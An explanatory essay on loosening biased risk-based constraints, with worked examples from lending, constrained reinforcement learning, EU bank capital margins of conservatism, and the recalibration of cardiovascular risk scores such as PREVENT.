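# When to loosen a learned safety constraint that is known to be biased

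## What it means to loosen a biased safety constraint

A learned safety constraint is a rule by which an automated system intervenes when a risk estimate computed from past data exceeds a set level. For example, a bank turns down a loan, a hospital starts a preventive treatment, a robot's controller rejects a movement, or a filter on an AI model blocks a request. Sometimes the people who run such a system discover that its estimates are too high on average, so it stops cases that should pass by their own standard. The obvious remedy is to loosen the constraint, which means changing it to let through some cases it used to stop. This is risky because the same change that corrects the error can also allow more harm.

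### A lender whose model predicts too many defaults

Take an imaginary lender that refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default exceeds 10%. The prediction is the score. The 10% is the limit, meaning the value of the score at which the constraint takes effect. Suppose now that the model predicts 3 percentage points too high, so that applicants with a score of 12% actually default 9% of the time. Those 3 points are the bias: the average difference between the score and the true risk, over a stated population, counted as positive when the score is too high. (The bias can't be exactly 3 points everywhere, since a score of 1% would then imply a negative risk. What decides who gets a loan is the bias near the limit.)

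The 10% limit makes sense if a default costs the lender nine times what a repaid loan earns. Lending at a true risk of 10% then breaks even, because one default cancels the profit on nine good loans. Doctors can reason about treatment in the same way. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) interprets a 10% limit as a willingness to give up to nine unnecessary treatments for every necessary one. With the biased score, though, the lender stops lending at a true risk of 7%. At that risk, it turns away about thirteen people who would repay for each one who would default, a ratio nobody at the lender chose.

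Of 1,000 applicants with a score of 12%, 910 would repay and 90 would default. The 910 are false alarms, harmless cases that the constraint stops. If a repaid loan earns one unit of profit and a default loses nine, lending to all 1,000 would earn 910 units and lose 810, so refusing them costs the lender 100 units. But lending to them also turns the 90 defaulters into misses, harmful cases that the constraint lets through. Even a loosening that is right in every respect produces new misses, and someone who looks only at those will think it was a mistake.

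Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, call a score perfectly calibrated when, among people whose predicted risk is *v*, exactly a fraction *v* go on to have the outcome. The lender's score fails this test, and recalibration would adjust it until predictions and frequencies agree. False alarms alone are not evidence of bias, because even if the score were perfectly calibrated, 88% of the applicants refused at a score of 12% would have repaid.

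A designer may also set a limit low on purpose, adding a margin to cover uncertainty, as bank regulators require in some capital models. This margin is not an error, though a refused applicant can't tell the difference. Rothblum and Yona give a reason for wanting one. In their example, a treatment is worth giving once the true risk reaches 5%, which means that a necessary treatment does 19 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. If a patient's predicted risk is 4% and the score is perfect, the doctor should not treat. But if the score may be too high or too low, treating can be the better choice, because wrongly withholding treatment does much more harm than wrongly giving it. They derive the limit that minimises the worst-case loss from miscalibration of a given size, and it differs from the ordinary limit when one kind of mistake is sufficiently more harmful than the other.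 On data about traumatic brain injury, they found natural scenarios in which the more cautious limit led to better decisions. Their result concerns errors of unknown direction. The lender knows which way its model errs, but probably not by exactly how much, so it may still want some margin after correcting the bias.

### Raising the limit or lowering the score

The lender can loosen in two ways. It can raise the limit from 10% to 13%, or it can subtract 3 points from every score and keep the limit at 10%. Write *s* for the score, *t* for the limit and *b* for the bias. After the subtraction the lender refuses when the left-hand inequality holds, and after the rise in the limit it refuses when the right-hand one does:

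$$s - b > t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > t + b$$

These are the same inequality, so the two rules refuse exactly the same people.

Changing the limit can correct for more than a constant shift. Suppose the true risk is some increasing function *g* of the score, so that a higher score always means a higher risk even though the numbers are wrong. Then *g(s)* exceeds *t* exactly when *s* exceeds $g^{-1}(t)$, so a limit of $g^{-1}(t)$ on the raw score gives the same decisions as a limit of *t* on the corrected score. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found a practical example in models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Developers often resample their training data so that rare outcomes become as common as the rest, which inflates the predicted risks. In data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour, the inflated models with a limit of 50% caught roughly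 70% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared about three quarters of the benign ones. An ordinary model with the same limit caught only about 30% of the malignant tumours, but with its limit lowered to 19.2%, it performed about as well as the inflated models.

The inflated models' predictions were too high by about 1.3 to 1.5 on the log-odds scale, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of roughly 18% to 21%. A 50% limit on the inflated score is therefore nearly equivalent to a 19.2% limit on the uninflated score.

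However, the equivalence holds for only one decision at a time. Rothblum and Yona consider a single predictor that informs several decisions, and a lender's score often does the same, since it may also be used to set interest rates and reserves. Raising the limit on loans leaves the score just as wrong for those other uses. Leaving an inflated score in use can do harm. Any doctor who took the ovarian models' predictions at face value, and treated at a limit of 30% or more, would have done worse by the study's measure of clinical benefit than a doctor who treated nobody. A lender could also loosen the constraint twice by mistake. If the credit team raises the limit to 13% and the modelling team later subtracts 3 points from the score, the lender ends up accepting true risks of up to 13%.

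This assumes that the same correction is right for every applicant. Suppose instead that the model overstates risk by 4 points for the 80% of applicants who are salaried and *understates* it by 1 point for the 20% who are self-employed. The average bias is still 3 points (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1). The table shows the highest true risk at which each group can get a loan.

| Applicants | Bias | Original limit of 10% | Limit raised to 13% | Each group's own bias removed, limit of 10% |
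|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | +4 points | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Self-employed | −1 point | 11% | 14% | 10% |

Raising the limit still leaves the lender too strict with salaried applicants and makes it much too lax with self-employed ones, for whom the constraint was already slightly loose. Subtracting a flat 3 points from every score would have the same effect. A correction that differs between the groups would help, but no single limit on the raw score can provide one.

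A single limit is enough again once scores are calibrated within every group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that the limit that minimises expected loss is then the same for every group and depends only on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. For the lender, wrongly refusing costs 1 and wrongly lending costs 9, so the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The proof does not cover groups that nobody thought to separate.

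### Correcting an error and accepting more risk

The number that matters to the lender appears nowhere in its software. It is the highest true risk at which it will actually lend, which under a uniform bias is

$$\tau = t - b$$

The lender wants τ to be 10%, but a limit of 10% with a bias of 3 points gives 7%. Raising the limit to 13% brings τ to the intended 10%, which corrects the error without changing the tolerated risk. Raising the limit to 15% brings τ to 12%. Three points of that five-point increase correct the error, and the other two increase the tolerated risk.

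Accepting more risk is not wrong in itself. If the lender gets better at recovering bad debts, so that a default costs only seven times what a good loan earns, it should lend up to a true risk of 12.5%, even if its score is flawless. But accepting more risk needs a different argument from correcting a bias. Enough outcomes would establish how biased the model is for a given population, but deciding how much risk to tolerate also requires a choice about costs and who will bear them.

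Correcting a bias and accepting more risk look identical from outside. Suppose the lender raises its limit from 10% to 15% and explains that its model was overpredicting. If the bias is 5 points, the change is purely a correction. If the bias is 3 points, the lender is also taking some extra risk. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of the bias, and estimates are uncertain. When the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 5 points, a team under pressure to approve more loans can settle on 5 in good conscience. The team also has an incentive to choose the higher estimate, since new loans show up in this quarter's figures and defaults may take a year or more. And a correction sounds like a matter for the statisticians, whereas a decision to take more risk sounds like something the board should hear about.

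A safety margin makes it easier to loosen a biased constraint too far. Suppose a lender tolerates a true risk of 10% but sets its limit at 8% because it built its risk model on few applicants. If the model also overestimates risk by 3 points, the lender stops lending at a true risk of 5%. An analyst who compares that with the 10% policy may propose closing the whole 5-point gap. But 2 of those points are a deliberate margin, and the reason for it remains if the model still relies on few applicants.

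A lender can also overshoot without wanting to take more risk. If the true bias is 1 point and the lender subtracts 3, the new score is 2 points too low and the lender accepts true risks of up to 12%. An experiment in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) suggests that this kind of overshoot can stay hidden for a while. The experiment tested a rule that picks the best strategy among those with a high enough estimated chance of staying within a budget, using cost estimates that were made progressively too low. A modest error changed which strategy the rule picked, but the new pick still respected the budget. Violations rose only when the error was large enough to make an unacceptable strategy look acceptable. A more cautious rule, which used an upper bound on the cost, had no violations with underestimates of up to 30%, but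 its outcomes were worse at every level of error. A period without violations after a first loosening is therefore weak evidence that a second one would be safe.

### The constrained decision problem

Lenders judge applicants one at a time. A robot or a software agent takes many actions in sequence, and the harm from one may arrive much later. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, usually state the safety problem for such agents as follows:

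$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy earns on average, $J_C(\pi)$ is the total harm, or cost, it causes on average, and *d* is the budget for that harm. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average harm stays within the budget. In the lender's case, the policy is its rule for granting loans, the reward is interest, the cost is money lost to defaults, and *d* is the expected annual loss its board will tolerate.

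The point of this set-up is to keep reward and cost separate. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with the simpler method of subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. Under a budget, no amount of extra reward permits harm beyond *d*.

The catch is that $J_C$ means the harm that would really occur. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by defining both reward and cost under the true dynamics of the world, which the agent does not know. In practice the designer has only an estimate, often from a cost critic (a learned model of the future harm that follows an action), and that estimate equals the true cost plus some bias:

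$$\hat{J}_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi) + b(\pi)$$

Requiring the estimated cost to stay below the budget *d* means requiring the true cost to stay below *d* − *b*(π), where *b*(π) is the bias of the estimate. When the bias is positive, part of the budget goes unused. A designer can recover the unused part by subtracting the bias from the estimate, whereas raising *d* itself means accepting more harm. The two changes are easy to tell apart on paper unless someone adds *b*(π) to *d* and reports the sum as a new budget.

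The bias is written with a π because it can change with the policy. The lender's 3 points describe the people it used to lend to, and a looser rule brings in different people. An overestimate may even help in places. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that it discourages exploration, which is useful where violations are likely.

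The budget formulation also shows that "the tolerated risk stays fixed" is ambiguous. When the lender moves its limit to 13% to correct the bias, it still tolerates a 10% risk per applicant, but it makes more loans and should expect more defaults in total, which may exceed the board's budget for annual losses. A lender can also stay within a budget while exceeding the limit for some applicants. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes, a budget for expected cost restricts only an average, so a lender could meet a 10% average by making half its loans at a risk of 1% and half at 19%.

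*Towards Safe World Models* also distinguishes a hazard whose cost the model estimates wrongly from a hazard that the constraint omits, which matters before loosening any constraint. Suppose the lender's score covers ordinary default but not identity fraud, and suppose fraudsters tend to score between 10% and 13%. The score overestimates the risk of default, so correcting it is right as far as default is concerned. But the correction would also let in fraudsters whom the lender had been keeping out by luck.

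### When a loosening is legitimate

Whether the lender may raise its limit to 13% comes down to four questions.

1. Is the bias real? A few good years for the economy, or a small batch of outcomes, can make a sound score look too high.
2. Does the bias hold for the cases that will newly pass? The lender knows how its past borrowers turned out, and all of them scored 10% or less. The people it now proposes to admit score between 10% and 13%, and it has never lent to anyone like that under this rule.
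3. How large could the remaining risk be? The 3 points are an estimate, and the lender needs to know what it would be accepting if the true figure were 1 point, or if the new borrowers were worse than the old ones in some way that the score misses.
4. Who may accept that risk? The sales team gains from a looser limit, while the losses fall on shareholders, possibly on depositors, and on borrowers who take loans they cannot repay.

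## Separating error from deliberate caution in bank capital models

The lender with an 8% limit knew that 2 points of its strictness were deliberate. But in a large bank, many people adjust a model over many years, so it can be hard to tell how much of a high estimate of risk is caution and how much is error. European Union regulators deal with this by making banks record the two separately and treat them differently.

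The constraint here is a capital requirement. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. An inflated risk estimate ties up capital that could have supported other lending, though it doesn't forbid any particular loan. Lowering the estimate therefore loosens the constraint, much like raising the lender's limit.

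### From default records to a capital requirement

With its supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own records to estimate the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that harmonises banking rules, set out how to do this in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017). The bank ranks its borrowers and sorts them into grades of similar risk. It then sets each grade's PD to match the grade's long-run average default rate. For each past year, it takes the borrowers who were in the grade and not in default at the start, and works out what share of them defaulted at least once in the next twelve months. The long-run average is the mean of these yearly rates over a period with a suitable mix of good and bad years. (The records cover only people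 the bank agreed to lend to.)

Because of this averaging, a bank can't treat a few good years as proof that its PD is too high. It also can't lower the average by leaving out unfavorable records. It may drop a case only if the recorded default was not actually a default, or if the borrower belonged under a different model. If the data are unrepresentative in some other way, the bank must make an explicit adjustment that a supervisor can inspect.

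The bank then puts the PD into a formula that regulators chose. Casellina, Landini and Uberti (2021), in *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, an EBA staff paper that gives its authors' own views, derive it from a model in which the state of the economy pushes all borrowers towards or away from default together:

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD)+\sqrt{\omega}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{1-\omega}}\right)$$

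Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ω measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together. The result, *q*, is a worst-case default rate, which the loans should exceed in any year with probability only 1 − α. Regulators set α at 99.9%, so defaults should exceed *q* in only one year in a thousand, and they set ω at 15% for home mortgages. A PD of 1% then gives a worst-case default rate of about 11%. Ignoring some refinements, the required capital is the difference between *q* and the PD, multiplied by the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults.

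### First correct the bias, then add the margin

EU law requires banks to correct biases as far as possible and then to add a margin for the errors that may remain. To apply this, a bank first lists every deficiency that biases its estimate or makes it more uncertain. The EBA divides the sources of uncertainty into three categories:

- **Category A** covers faults in data or method, such as missing default dates, outdated ratings or a change in what counts as a default.
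- **Category B** covers changes that make the past a poorer guide to the future, such as looser lending standards, a new way of collecting debts or a new bankruptcy law.
- **Category C** is general estimation error, which exists even when the data are flawless because the bank has only so many observations.

The correction is called an appropriate adjustment. Under paragraph 38 of the guidelines, it can move the PD up or down, and the bank must provide evidence that the result is a best estimate, even when the correction raises the PD. The EBA is somewhat more suspicious of downward corrections. A bank with too many bad years in its records may adjust its long-run average downwards, but the EBA says the result should fall below the observed average only in exceptional cases.

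The bank adds a margin of conservatism to its best estimate. For categories A and B, the margin covers the uncertainty that remains after an adjustment and any deficiency that the bank couldn't correct. For category C, it should reflect how widely the estimate would vary from one set of data to another. The bank adds the three margins together. None may be negative, and the category C margin must be greater than zero.

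Some respondents to the draft guidelines wanted a zero margin wherever a deficiency already made the estimate conservative. This would use a known bias as the safety margin, but the size of a bias doesn't measure how uncertain the estimate is. A data error might inflate one grade's probability of default far more than caution requires and barely affect another's. The final guidelines instead require margins for categories A and B to be proportionate to the uncertainty that the deficiencies cause.

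Keeping the best estimate separate from the margin also lets a bank use the estimate alone for internal purposes where that is more appropriate, though it must include the margin when it calculates capital. This avoids the problems of using one inflated score for several decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a grade has 240 defaults in 10,000 borrower-years, where a borrower-year is one borrower observed for one year. The default rate is 2.4%. Assume for now that the borrower-years are independent. The guidelines do not prescribe a formula for the margins, but they mention a 90% confidence interval as one option. Suppose the bank uses one-sided 90% margins, so it adds 1.28 standard errors.

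Before anyone notices a problem, the only margin is the one for general estimation error:

$$1.28\times\sqrt{\frac{0.024\times 0.976}{10{,}000}} \;=\; 1.28\times 0.153\% \;\approx\; 0.20\%$$

The bank therefore uses a PD of 2.60%.

An auditor then discovers that the bank's software recorded some late-posted payments as defaults. After checking a sample of files, the bank estimates that this inflated the default rate by 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.1 points. The appropriate adjustment lowers the best estimate to 2.0%. But the 0.4 is itself uncertain, so the bank adds a category A margin of 1.28 × 0.1, or 0.13 points. It also recalculates the category C margin at the lower default rate:

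$$1.28\times\sqrt{\frac{0.020\times 0.980}{10{,}000}} \;=\; 1.28\times 0.140\% \;\approx\; 0.18\%$$

The new PD is 2.00% + 0.13% + 0.18%, or 2.31%. The last column of the table shows the result if the bank then checked every file and found exactly 40 false defaults.

| | Before discovery | After the sample check | After checking every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded default rate | 2.40% | 2.40% | 2.40% |
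| Appropriate adjustment | none | −0.40% | −0.40% |
| Best estimate | 2.40% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Category A margin | none | 0.13% | none |
| Category C margin | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| PD used for capital | 2.60% | 2.31% | 2.18% |

The bias was 0.4 points, but the PD falls by only 0.29 at first. An analyst who went straight from 2.60% to 2.0% would wrongly discard the category C margin, which had nothing to do with the software fault, and treat an estimate from a sample of files as exact.

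If these loans are mortgages and the bank loses 20% of a loan when a borrower defaults, the formula requires about €3.7 million of capital for every €100 million of loans before the discovery and about €3.4 million after the sample check. With a PD of 2.0% it would require €3.1 million, but more than half of the reduction from €3.7 million would come from removing deliberate caution.

### When a bank may reduce a margin

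In the example, the category A margin disappears once the bank has checked every file, which is also how the EBA's rules work. A bank must plan to fix its deficiencies within a reasonable time, and it may reduce the margins for categories A and B as it fixes them. It can eliminate the margins only after it has fixed the deficiency in every affected part of the rating system. An adjustment doesn't count as a fix, so a bank that keeps subtracting 0.4 points still has to repair its software.

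A quiet period with few defaults is not among these conditions. That seems right, since a bank can't tell from a few good years whether its software still miscounts late payments. Category B is less clear, because a bank can't repair a change in bankruptcy law. Presumably the margin in that category shrinks as the records come to include enough defaults under the new law.

By contrast, the bank reviews the category C margin regularly as new data arrive, and the margin may get smaller but never reaches zero.

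The guidelines also guard against too much caution. Under paragraph 48, banks should ensure that excessive adjustments do not distort their estimates and capital requirements. The EBA explained that, without this safeguard, a bank could add so many adjustments and margins that its PDs no longer reflected risk.

### Estimation error in the capital formula

Casellina and colleagues show that an unbiased PD estimate does not lead to an unbiased capital requirement. They simulated 2 million histories, each with five yearly default rates, the shortest record a bank may use, for a portfolio of 5,000 borrowers. They set ω at 30%, above the regulatory maximum of 24%, to make the estimation error especially large. For each history they averaged the five default rates, as a bank would, and put the average into the capital formula.

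The estimated worst-case default rates were too low on average. With a true probability of default (PD) of 1%, the rate that the portfolio should exceed in one year out of a hundred is 10.4%, but the estimates averaged 9.6%. The estimates were also too low on average at true PDs of 0.1%, 5% and 10%.

The averages of the yearly default rates were unbiased, so the cause is the shape of the formula. Required capital rises steeply with PD when the PD is low, and then more slowly. With the mortgage value of ω and α at 99.9%, a true PD of 1% gives a worst-case default rate of 11.0%. An estimate of 0.5% gives 6.7%, and an estimate of 1.5% gives 14.6%. The two estimates average 1%, but their results average only 10.7%. A bank with unbiased PD estimates could therefore still hold too little capital on average. This is a good argument for never letting the category C margin fall to zero, and it applies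 to any learned constraint that passes its score through a similar curve.

The paper's proposed correction replaces the average default rate with the upper end of a confidence interval around it. A simulation sets the confidence level, rather than a convention such as 90%, so that next year's default rate will exceed the estimated worst case exactly as often as the regulator intends. For α = 99.9%, that is one year in a thousand. In the simulated setting with a default probability of 1%, this requires a confidence level of 97%. A lower level is enough when records are longer or borrowers are less correlated. For Italian households, with 13 years of data and an average default rate of 1.44%, a level of roughly 75% was enough, and the correction raised the worst-case default rate from 14.2% to 16.1%.

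Casellina and colleagues also reject the worked example's assumption that borrowers default independently. Borrowers default together in recessions, so 1,000 borrowers in the same year provide much less information than 1,000 independent draws. In the capital model, a bank with a large portfolio can estimate its average default rate more precisely only by observing more years.

If the 10,000 borrower-years in the example came from ten years with 1,000 borrowers each, and ω were 15%, the category C margin after the correction would be about 0.9 points instead of 0.18. The correction would then lower the PD from roughly 3.4% to 3.0%, instead of from 2.60% to 2.31%. The choice of formula for this margin therefore affects the PD more than the data error did. These figures may still be too low, because they assume that one year's default rate is unrelated to the next year's, which is usually not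 true of real data.

The size of the margin may also depend on what regulators call rating philosophy. Some banks move borrowers between grades as the economy changes, which keeps each grade's default rate fairly stable. Others leave borrowers where they are, so each grade's default rate rises and falls with the economy. In November 2025, someone asked the EBA whether the margin should be aligned with this choice, suggesting that every bank needs a margin but that the philosophy could indirectly affect its size. The EBA rejected the question in December, saying the guidelines were already explicit about the margin's purpose and scope. The guidelines exempt neither philosophy. But if category C reflects how much an estimate could vary, grades whose default rates swing with the economy should generally need a larger margin.

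### Do margins count the same risk twice?

Lenders objected to the margins from the start. BBA, BSA and CML (2017), three associations of British lenders, argued that a margin should apply only until a bank has fixed its errors. They added that PDs may already contain some caution, since people use judgement when they build models. In ESBG's *Response to consultation on Guidelines PD estimation, LGD estimation*, European savings banks complained that the draft required a separate margin for each deficiency, so a bank with two related deficiencies would cover the same problem twice.

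The EBA accepted part of this. It cut the number of categories from four to three and let banks group deficiencies within a category. It also confirmed that banks could reduce margins after fixing the problems behind them, although some respondents doubted that supervisors would allow this in practice. But it refused to drop the margins, since the law requires them and even a corrected estimate remains uncertain. The lenders' argument about temporary margins seems right for categories A and B, where the final text is largely consistent with it, but it fails for category C because no bank will ever have unlimited data.

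The complaint about double counting has some force even in the simple example. If the two errors were independent, the standard method would be to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total margin of 0.22 points. Adding the margins gives 0.31, which corresponds to about 96% confidence rather than 90%. The EBA argues that the errors are not independent, because adjustments for categories A and B can affect the general estimation error. It chose simple addition because it was easy to apply consistently. That is a reasonable choice for a regulator, but it means banks often hold larger margins than their stated confidence level implies.

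A deeper version of the complaint concerns the 99.9% confidence level in the capital formula. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, said in 2005 that it chose such a high level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. If so, the formula already contains a margin for estimation error, and the European margin is a second one. Casellina and colleagues tested this too. If regulators want protection against a one-in-a-hundred year, the true figure in the simulation with a PD of 1% is 10.4%, while the estimates at 99.9% averaged 20.0%, so the higher confidence level covers the estimation error many times over. But if regulators want protection against a one-in-a-thousand year, the formula has no spare margin and the extra one is necessary. The data can't show which level of protection regulators want.

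The British rules share this structure because the United Kingdom kept the EU's 2013 capital regulation, including the duty to add a margin, in its own law when it left the EU. Its regulator has since moved away from the EU on some details. According to the EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026), near-final British rules from September 2024 would stop banks from estimating PDs on a continuous scale, where each borrower can have a different PD. On such a scale, a "grade" may contain one borrower, whose observed default rate can only be 0% or 100%, so banks have to group borrowers anyway to check whether their PDs are biased.

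The same EBA discussion paper, published in February 2026, proposes to simplify the margins. For categories A and B, banks could choose a simpler fallback method when measuring the parts of a margin separately is difficult or risks double counting. For category C, the EBA would standardise the calculation, because banks currently use very different methods. The EBA concedes that some of these give excessively conservative results for portfolios with few defaults. The proposals are preliminary and do not bind the EBA.

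EBF (2026), the European Banking Federation's response, supports optional fallbacks but raises the concern that supervisors will come to treat them as minimums. It also argues that banks should be able to ignore data problems that affect only a very small share of a sample. A fallback set as a fixed add-on would weaken the incentive to measure a bias more precisely, because a bank that halved the uncertainty of its correction would gain nothing. In the worked example, where the margin depends on that uncertainty, halving it would reduce the category A margin from 0.13 to 0.06 points.

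For category C, the federation favours a method based on the standard error, with exceptions for unusual portfolios. The method would have to specify which assumption about defaults banks should use, because the standard error in the worked example is 0.14 points if borrowers default independently and about 0.7 points if they default together as the capital formula assumes.

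## Measuring the bias and resetting the limit in clinical risk scores

A bank that finds false defaults in its records knows why its estimate was too high, but doctors often know only that a score's predictions don't match what later happened to patients. They then have to work out the size and cause of the mismatch. American cardiologists spent more than ten years doing this for a score that predicts the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2026 they replaced the score and changed its limits at the same time.

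### The 2013 score and its replacement

In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published a risk score called the pooled cohort equations. It uses age, sex, race, smoking, diabetes, cholesterol and blood pressure to estimate a person's ten-year risk of an "event", meaning a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. The two organisations advised doctors to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when the score reached 7.5%.

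A high clinical risk score triggers protection, whereas the lender's high score triggers a refusal. In a false alarm, a person takes a statin for years but would have stayed well without it, and in a miss, a person goes without a statin and has an event. Loosening the constraint means treating fewer people, so overcorrecting the score takes a useful drug away from people who need it.

In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) built the replacement, PREVENT, from the records of 3.3 million adults and tested it on another 3.3 million. The old score came from five research studies with about 25,000 participants. PREVENT adds a measure of kidney function and leaves out race. For the same person, its prediction is usually 40% to 50% lower than the old score's.

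### Comparing observed with expected events

The simplest measure of bias is the ratio of observed to expected events. Researchers take a group of people whose outcomes they know, add up the predicted risks to get the expected number of events, and divide the actual number by it:

$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if person *i* had an event and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is that person's score. A ratio of 1 means the score is right on average, and a ratio below 1 means it is too high.

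*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) reports this ratio for 6,098 people who joined a long-running American study between 2000 and 2002. Over about ten years, 366 of them had an event. In each of four risk categories, the old score's ratio was between 0.50 and 0.64, while PREVENT's was between 0.81 and 1.15. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* cites an analysis of three other groups in which the old score overestimated risk by 75% to 150%, which corresponds to ratios between 0.57 and 0.40.

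When the ratio is constant, the bias in percentage points grows with the score. At a ratio of 0.6, a score of 5% is 2 points too high and a score of 20% is 8 points too high. Subtracting the same number of points from every score would therefore correct low scores too much and high ones too little.

The ratio is also less certain near the limit than it is overall. In the data that Murphy and colleagues used, 740 people had an old score between 5% and 7.5%, just below the limit. Of these, 23 had an event, while the score predicted around 45. With so few events, any ratio between about 0.3 and 0.75 is plausible for this group, even though the whole study had thousands of participants.

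### The calibration intercept and slope

A score can have a ratio of 1 and still be wrong for almost everyone, if it is too high for some people and too low for others. The usual way to detect this is logistic recalibration, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, describe it and apply it to the 2013 score. It converts each score *s* to log-odds and fits a straight line to the outcomes:

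$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here *p* is the corrected risk, $\alpha_0$ is the calibration intercept and $\alpha_1$ is the calibration slope. If the score is calibrated, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept lowers everyone's odds by the same proportion. For example, an intercept of −0.51 multiplies the odds by 0.6, which corrects a score of 7.5% to 4.6%.

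A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. Suppose the slope is 0.65 and the score is correct for people with a risk of 5%. Someone with a score of 20% then has a true risk of about 13%, and someone with a score of 1% has one of about 1.8%. No change to the intercept can fix both errors.

This happened when researchers adapted the old score to a Chinese population. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compares two methods. The first produced nearly correct averages, with observed-to-expected ratios of 0.96 for women and 0.98 for men, but slopes of only 0.63 and 0.66, a problem that anyone checking only the averages would have missed. The second method raised the slopes to 0.94 and 1.01. For men, it also cut the typical gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

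Neither method improved the score's ranking of patients. Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it affects treatment in the same way as moving the limit. Mishra and colleagues prove that, for a given limit, a recalibrated version of a score does the most good exactly when it is calibrated at that limit. Errors far from the limit don't affect who gets treated.

Ordinary logistic recalibration does not account for this. It fits two numbers to the whole population, most of whom may be far from the limit. Mishra and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose observed risk is close to the limit, or to a range around it, such as 5% to 10% for statins. This method effectively uses less data, so its estimates are less precise. They recommend reporting the average weight, which shows roughly what share of the data the method uses.

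### Calibration within groups

An average can hide errors within groups, as it did for the lender, even when the average is correct. Suppose a score gives 10,000 patients a risk of 6% each, and 600 of them have an event. The ratio of observed to predicted events is exactly 1. But if 8,000 of the patients belong to one group and have 440 of the events, their event rate is 5.5%, while the other 2,000 patients have 160 events, a rate of 8%.

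| | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Ratio | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 8,000 | 480 | 440 | 0.92 | 5.5% |
| Smaller group | 2,000 | 120 | 160 | 1.33 | 8.0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 600 | 600 | 1.00 | 6.0% |

With a limit of 7.5%, nobody in the smaller group gets a statin, although their true risk is above the limit. The error is easy to find with 160 events against an expected 120, but with a tenth of the data, 16 events against an expected 12 would look like chance.

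PREVENT has a similar problem. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites validation data in which the slope of observed against predicted risk was 1.26 for Black adults and 1.06 for White adults. These slopes are calculated without converting risk to log-odds, so a slope above 1 means the score is too low. The old score's slopes were 0.56 and 0.52, so it was much too high for both groups, by similar proportions. PREVENT is close to correct for White adults but about a fifth too low for Black adults. A Black patient with a PREVENT score of 6% may have a true risk of about 7.5%.

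PREVENT's developers left out race because it is a social construct and a poor proxy for the things that affect risk. The old score had much larger errors, so the gap is not a reason to go back to it. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores in 361,778 primary care patients, and PREVENT did better overall and within racial and ethnic groups. But because of the gap, lowering everyone's predictions withdraws more protection from some groups than their true risk justifies.

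Recalibration doesn't necessarily remove such gaps. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, researchers recalibrated a version of the old score for Singapore and tested it on two sets of people. The recalibrated score did better in both, but in one it still misestimated risk for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a stricter method, multicalibration, which checks many groups at once. Researchers list the groups they care about, including overlapping ones such as Asian women, and divide each group into cells by predicted risk. An algorithm then adjusts the predictions until, in every cell, the average prediction is within a chosen amount of the actual rate of events. The main analysis allowed a difference of 1 percentage point and ignored cells with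 less than 0.1% of the sample to avoid fitting noise. An error of 1 point would still be large for a statin limit of 5%.

Some groups need a separate rule. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* found that PREVENT estimates much lower risks for people with HIV than the old score did, and raised the concern that these may be underestimates. The 2026 guideline recommends statins for people with HIV aged 40 to 75 whatever their score, so an error in the score can't remove that recommendation.

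Bias can also depend on how a clinic fills in missing measurements. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, tested PREVENT on 127,151 patients with complete records and on a larger set of 406,230, in which they replaced missing measurements with typical values. PREVENT underestimated risk more in the larger set. A hospital that measures the bias only in patients with complete records may therefore misjudge it for everyone else.

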